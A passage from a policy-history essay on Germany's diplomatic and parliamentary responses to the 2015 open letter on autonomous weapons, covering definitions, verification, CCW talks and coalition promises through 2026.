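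The letter's argument depends less than the campaign's on whether a robot can recognise fighters. Its signatories feared that someone would use the weapons to kill the members of one ethnic group. A robot that sorts people by clothing and skin colour, as the one in Bonn did, cannot identify fighters, but it might already be good enough for such killings. Better recognition would help a murderous army as much as a law-abiding one.

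### Attack and defence

The letter would ban only "offensive" weapons, a term Kreowski and Lye thought untenable. The military examples in the German press mostly support them. Brimmers lists the Phalanx guns on American warships and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot at incoming missiles and rockets and look clearly defensive. The Samsung sentry gun on the Korean border is also defensive, but it is aimed at people. Bishop feared that North Korea would copy it, and a copy could be moved across the border. Israel's Harpy drone, described in the 2014 essay, automatically attacks any radar whose signal its database lists as unfriendly. It is an offensive weapon, but its targets are often part of air defences.

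It might be better to distinguish between weapons that target people and those that target objects. Wellbrink made this distinction when he called it ethically unacceptable for fully autonomous robots to use weapons against people. A ban on this basis would allow Germany's MANTIS guns, which fire at rockets and mortar shells, but not the Korean sentry. The distinction isn't perfect, since people operate the radars that a Harpy destroys, but an engineer could at least apply it.

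Armies want autonomy for the same reason in attack and defence. In *Autonome Waffensysteme*, the Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag (2020), the German parliament's technology assessment office, explains that an autonomous weapon reacts faster because it does not have to wait for a data link or a human operator's decision. A ban that exempted defensive systems would therefore still let armies develop much of what an offensive system needs.

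It later became clearer how much autonomous weapons technology was already in use. IMI cited a count by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI of 381 systems with autonomous functions, which left out munitions such as cruise missiles. Neither states nor scholars had agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, so the discussion had shifted to human control. This avoids sorting weapons into offensive and defensive, but in *Scenarios of Interaction*, researchers at the University of Bonn observe that "meaningful human control", often still as vague as Sauer had found it, has a calming effect on public debate.

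### Could anyone check?

Bishop was the only person in these German texts to propose a way to check compliance. He thought inspectors could make unannounced visits to countries such as China, the United States, Israel and Russia. He was cautiously optimistic about the UN and more worried about the arms lobby. Brimmers described ICRAC's aim as a ban on testing autonomous weapons for war, and used this to answer two *Guardian* writers who had asked whether a ban would harm AI research as a whole. Civilian research could continue under a test ban, but inspectors would have to detect the tests themselves, and a small drone can be tested in little more than a field.

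The signatories had pointed to chemical and biological weapons as proof that bans succeed. The chemical weapons treaty has an inspectorate, which can look for particular substances and the plants that make them, but the biological weapons treaty has none. Autonomous weapons look more like biological weapons in this respect, because the decisive component is software and much of the rest is on sale to anyone. The NATO organisers in Bonn were openly looking for civilian technology to adopt. The Korean sentry gun that Russell described would look the same to an inspector whether or not a human had to approve the shot.

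An incident in Libya shows how hard it is to establish, even afterwards, whether an attack was autonomous. Blätter discussed a UN report on a Turkish-made Kargu quadcopter said to have attacked autonomously there in March 2020. The 2015 letter had given a very similar example. The UN experts wrote that the drone could attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not document who or what had chosen the target in any particular strike. When asked at the end of 2023, in a podcast of the civic education agency bpb, whether killer robots existed yet, the technology journalist Thomas Reintjes called it a difficult question and spoke of rumours.

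A treaty could still restrict sales on the open market. A manufacturer that sells weapons by the thousand has to advertise what they can do, so a government can forbid the sale without inspecting the code. This would slow the spread of ready-made "Kalashnikovs", but it would do much less to stop a group that buys civilian drones and installs the software itself.

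## What the Foreign Office and the Bundestag said about autonomous weapons

Germany had taken a position on autonomous weapons before the open letter and its press coverage in July 2015. German diplomats first spoke publicly about the weapons in May 2013. That autumn the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) made a promise about them in their coalition agreement.

### The promise of 2013

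The promise was part of a compromise on drones. The CDU/CSU had wanted to buy unmanned aircraft for combat as well as reconnaissance. Darmstädter Signal (2013), an association of soldiers critical of German defence policy, quotes the resulting agreement, in which the parties rejected illegal killings with armed drones and promised to bring such drones into arms control agreements. They also promised to work for "eine völkerrechtliche Ächtung vollautomatisierter Waffensysteme" (an *Ächtung* under international law of fully automated weapons systems) that take the decision to use weapons away from humans.

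The natural reading is that the parties promised to seek a binding prohibition, though they set no date and named no treaty. *Ächtung* alone could mean only condemnation, but "under international law" implies that it would be binding.

That same November, the CCW states decided to start their talks. *Anlauf für Verbot ‚von ‚Killer-Robotern‘ in der UN-Waffenkonvention* (2013), a post on the defence blog Augen geradeaus!, joked that the United Nations was already following the coalition's lead. Its headline shows that German defence journalists used "Killer-Roboter", in quotation marks, almost two years before the letter.

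### Germany in the chair

Michael Biontino, the German ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, chaired the second CCW meeting on LAWS from 13 to 17 April 2015. In *Report on Activities* (2015), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Mary Wareham counted representatives of 90 countries and 50 campaigners. Thirty invited experts opened the sessions. Ten of them were women, whereas all 18 experts the year before had been men. Two of the 2015 experts, Marcel Dickow and Colonel Wolfgang Richter, came from the SWP, the institute that advises the German government, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015).

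The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) had written to Germany in January with suggestions for the programme. It wanted the meeting to focus on the ethics of letting a machine decide on life and death. It proposed the Nobel laureate Jody Williams, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala and Jürgen Altmann to speak about the effects on international peace and security. None of the three was among the 30 experts. Altmann later told the Bundestag that the Geneva meetings had neglected strategic stability.

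Stuart Russell, who had the idea for the letter, was the first expert to speak. He told the delegates that autonomy was easy to define and that a ban would not hold back useful AI. He also thought an inspector should be able to tell from a weapon's software or hardware whether it allowed meaningful human control, presumably assuming that governments would permit the inspection. He said the AI and robotics community was working out its position on a ban because its reputation would suffer if it kept silent. German diplomats thus heard the case for a ban from one of the letter's organisers, and a hint that something like the letter was coming, more than three months before German newspapers reported it.

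As chairman, Biontino could not push for a German proposal. His mandate, which the UN disarmament office UNODA reproduces, was to submit a report "objectively reflecting the discussions held". In UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015), he said he aimed to give room "in a balanced way" to all the issues. The German delegation therefore spoke separately. On the Monday it called full autonomy a line that states should not cross, according to the Permanent Mission of Greece in Geneva's *Statement by Greece at the CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015). On the Wednesday it sided with Noel Sharkey in his argument with Ronald Arkin, saying that, in its view, such weapons would not be technically capable of complying with the laws of war.

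Wareham reports that on the Friday Germany said it would not accept an autonomous system alone deciding over life and death "without any possibility for a human intervention". It therefore ruled out developing or acquiring LAWS. The letter's definition is wider, since it covers weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention". A gun that fires by itself while a soldier watches meets the letter's definition, but Germany's statement does not rule it out if the soldier could switch it off. MANTIS, the Bundeswehr's camp defence system, works this way.

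Germany asked for a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that would "discuss and propose transparency measures", such as publishing how each state checks whether a new weapon is lawful. It did not ask for a ban. The campaign also wanted a GGE, but as a step towards a decision in late 2016 to start negotiating a treaty. Cuba, Ecuador, Pakistan and the Vatican again called for a ban, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine did so for the first time. Croatia, Ireland and Sri Lanka wanted to keep a prohibition under discussion.

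Russia, China, India and Belarus called even transparency premature. India warned that talking only about transparency would legitimise producing the weapons, a worry many campaigners would have shared.

Greece raised a difficulty with the German position, though it was not criticising Germany. It asked what the legal basis for a ban would be if autonomous weapons could one day obey the laws of war perfectly. Germany's technical objection would then no longer apply, leaving an ethical one. The only legal principle Greece could think of was the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Greece doubted that this was enough to create a new rule, whereas Russia called the clause a very significant barrier to such weapons. If public conscience counts in law, public reactions to an open letter might count as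 evidence of it, but a headline about *Kampfroboter* is poor evidence.

### The summer and autumn of 2015

The Bundestag was in its summer recess when the letter appeared. Members returned for special sittings on financial aid for Greece, and they could still put written questions to the government during the recess. The Bundestag's *Schriftliche Fragen* (2015) for the week of 7 September contains 88 questions with the government's answers. Refugees come up repeatedly, but none of the questions is about autonomous weapons.

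Members who might have asked about the letter were still asking about weapons. Jan van Aken of the Left asked about exports of small arms, Agnieszka Brugger of the Greens asked about exports to Iran of goods with military uses, and her colleague Katja Keul asked for the wording of a principle in NATO's targeting doctrine. These questions come from one week's list, six weeks after the letter, so someone may have asked about the letter earlier. Still, the list suggests that the letter was not a pressing matter in parliament by the time members came back. Brugger and Keul did not cite it in a question to the government until 2018.

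The CCW states met again on 12 and 13 November 2015. Biontino spoke for Germany on the first day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2015). The *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2015* (2016), the federal government's annual disarmament report to the Bundestag, describes the negotiations over further talks. Germany had campaigned hard for a formal expert group before the meeting, but most member states resisted. They agreed instead to a third informal meeting in April 2016, again with Germany in the chair. For the first time, this meeting could make recommendations by consensus, which would go to the convention's review conference that December.

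This was a modest step forward, smaller than the one Germany had wanted since April. The government does not mention the letter anywhere in the report's section on LAWS. It describes the weapons as "conceivable" in the future, depending on progress in robotics and AI, whereas the researchers had written that they were feasible within years. It also says Germany worked to draw attention to the subject in 2015 by holding a workshop in Berlin, paying for UN seminars, commissioning an SWP project group to define autonomy and starting a discussion among the G7 states. The letter had drawn far more attention than any of these, but the government was reporting on its own work and had no particular reason to mention it.

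### A declaration first, or a ban

The review conference of December 2016 set up the formal expert group, but its first meeting was delayed because states had not paid their contributions to the convention. In August 2017, at an informal event organised by Germany, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) complained that months had passed without progress and said it was urging the main debtors to pay. When the group met in November, Germany and France submitted a joint paper proposing that states first make a political declaration on human control. Transparency measures, a committee of scientific advisers and a military code of conduct would come later.

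The Greens, then in opposition, thought this fell short of the coalition's promise. In 2018, Keul, Brugger and Tobias Lindner headed a *Kleine Anfrage*, a set of questions that the government must answer in writing. They cited the 2015 letter alongside a similar appeal from 2017 by 116 company founders, and wrote that the researchers had called on governments to seek an *Ächtung* without delay. The letter had named no addressee and had asked for a "ban", which the Greens had now translated with the ambiguous German word in a parliamentary document.

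In *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018), the Bundesregierung said it wanted LAWS outlawed, but the member states disagreed so much that this did not seem achievable for the time being. It would therefore seek a mandate to negotiate the declaration. It believed the Franco-German paper could bridge the differences and keep hardened positions from stalling the talks. The Greens also asked whether Germany would support a mandate to negotiate a ban treaty from 2019. Without saying yes or no, the government referred them to an earlier answer, in which it had called the Franco-German options the only concrete suggestions so far for continuing the work.

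The Bundesregierung gave another argument for the same approach in the outer space chapter of its disarmament report for 2015. It explained that a code of conduct, unlike an arms control treaty, doesn't require states to define the technologies they want to prohibit. This would also be an advantage for autonomous weapons, which the diplomats had still not managed to define. But the report shows that states can block voluntary rules too. In July 2015, the month of the letter, 109 states met in New York to discuss a code of conduct for space. The non-aligned states and the BRICS group, which includes Russia, China and India, prevented the meeting from moving on to negotiations.

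This weakens the government's tactical case. In the CCW, a single state can block a declaration as easily as a treaty. Asking for a declaration instead helps only if opponents object to it less, and some had already objected to transparency. Germany could also have called for a ban and later accepted a declaration as a compromise. The government could fairly reply that a ban without the United States, Russia or Israel would not restrain the armies most likely to build such weapons. Supporters of a ban could point to Dickow's argument that a treaty establishes a norm over time, even for states that don't join it.

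The campaign and the government agreed more on substance than on form. Wareham explains that, for the campaign, a duty to keep meaningful human control has the same result as a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The government wanted to include human control in its declaration. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether and how soon the rule should be binding and, less openly, about which weapons it would cover.

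### What the government meant by autonomous

The Bundesregierung limited all its 2018 answers to future weapons that are completely outside human decision-making. It excluded systems with only some autonomous functions, giving mine clearance and military protection systems as examples. On this basis it could say that the Bundeswehr had no autonomous or even partly autonomous weapons. The Bundeswehr's weapons were either remotely controlled or "automatisiert", meaning they followed pre-programmed algorithms.

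The government's wording is awkward because the coalition promised in 2013 to seek a ban on weapons that were "vollautomatisiert" (fully automated), yet five years later the government used "automated" to describe the acceptable kind. The distinction between automated and autonomous weapons is also weak, because a weapon that chooses its own targets follows algorithms too. In another answer, the government rejected weapons that take away the human decision to use force "gegen Personen" (against people). This position is close to Lieutenant Colonel Wellbrink's distinction between people and objects, and it is clearer than the distinction based on automation because it doesn't depend on what automation means.

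The narrow definition allowed much research to continue. The Greens asked whether France's reported plan to invest €100 million a year in AI for weapons was compatible with the joint paper. The government replied that France had taken a position against developing LAWS, but that this did not rule out research on AI for weapons with autonomous functions. It said that Germany had no research projects on LAWS and planned none. Under this definition, the work on tracking people that the peace movement criticised would not count as LAWS research.

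The government partly agreed with the letter about the danger, accepting that autonomous functions could strengthen existing trends towards rearmament. But it thought the uncontrolled spread of technology such as software was a much greater risk than the spread of finished weapons. If so, a ban on finished weapons would do less to address the greater risk.

The government's least convincing answer was about German law. The Greens asked whether Germany would outlaw the weapons at home, whatever happened in Geneva. The government replied that international law and arms control treaties already bound it, and that it planned no further legislation. No other state could have vetoed a German law, and since the government had already ruled out acquiring LAWS, a ban would only have limited its freedom to reverse that decision.

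### From 2018 to 2026

CDU/CSU and SPD made a new promise about autonomous weapons when they renewed their coalition in 2018. Völkerrechtsblog's *Where does Germany stand on autonomous weapons?* (2020) translates it as "We want to condemn them worldwide." The German verb, *ächten*, has two meanings, and "condemn" is the weaker one. The 2018 promise lacked the words "under international law", which had made the 2013 version fairly clear.

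Foreign Minister Heiko Maas took the promise to the United Nations, where he asked other states to join a German initiative for the *Ächtung* of fully autonomous weapons before it was too late. In an open letter published by Brot für die Welt (2019), a Protestant aid organisation, the signatories told Maas that they had heard this with great interest and shared the concern. In November 2019, the CCW states adopted guiding principles that include human responsibility, human control within the chain of command and the full application of international law to all future weapons. The German Federal Foreign Office called them the first "politically binding" (but not legally binding) rules on the subject and said they met many German demands.

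In a study for the SWP, the German experts Dahlmann and Dickow argued that if Germany wanted to outlaw LAWS internationally, it should first define human control, for example in a strategy paper from the defence ministry. They thought the government was neglecting this more basic task. The criticism applied to both sides, since a binding treaty would need the definition even more than a declaration would.

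The letter continued to appear in parliamentary papers. Frank Sauer cited it in a footnote to written evidence for the Bundestag, where he preferred to discuss the relationship between human and machine and avoid the vague term "artificial intelligence". By late 2020 all the parties agreed that no machine should kill a person without human involvement. Völkerrechtsblog called this agreement deceptive because the parties still disagreed on central questions. The Bundestag rejected motions on autonomous weapons from the Greens and the Left.

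The Greens entered government in December 2021 with the SPD and the liberal FDP. Two of the three members who had headed the 2018 questions, Keul and Lindner, became ministers of state in the Foreign Office. The new coalition agreement again rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control and promised to work actively for their international *Ächtung*. The Greens had pressed the previous government to say what it was doing to achieve this.

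Germany voted for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and December 2024. In the first, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and in the second it arranged consultations in New York, where no single government has a veto. Neither resolution prohibits anything. In Geneva, the expert group had until the November 2026 review conference to agree on the elements of an instrument. Its mandate left open whether that instrument would be legally binding.
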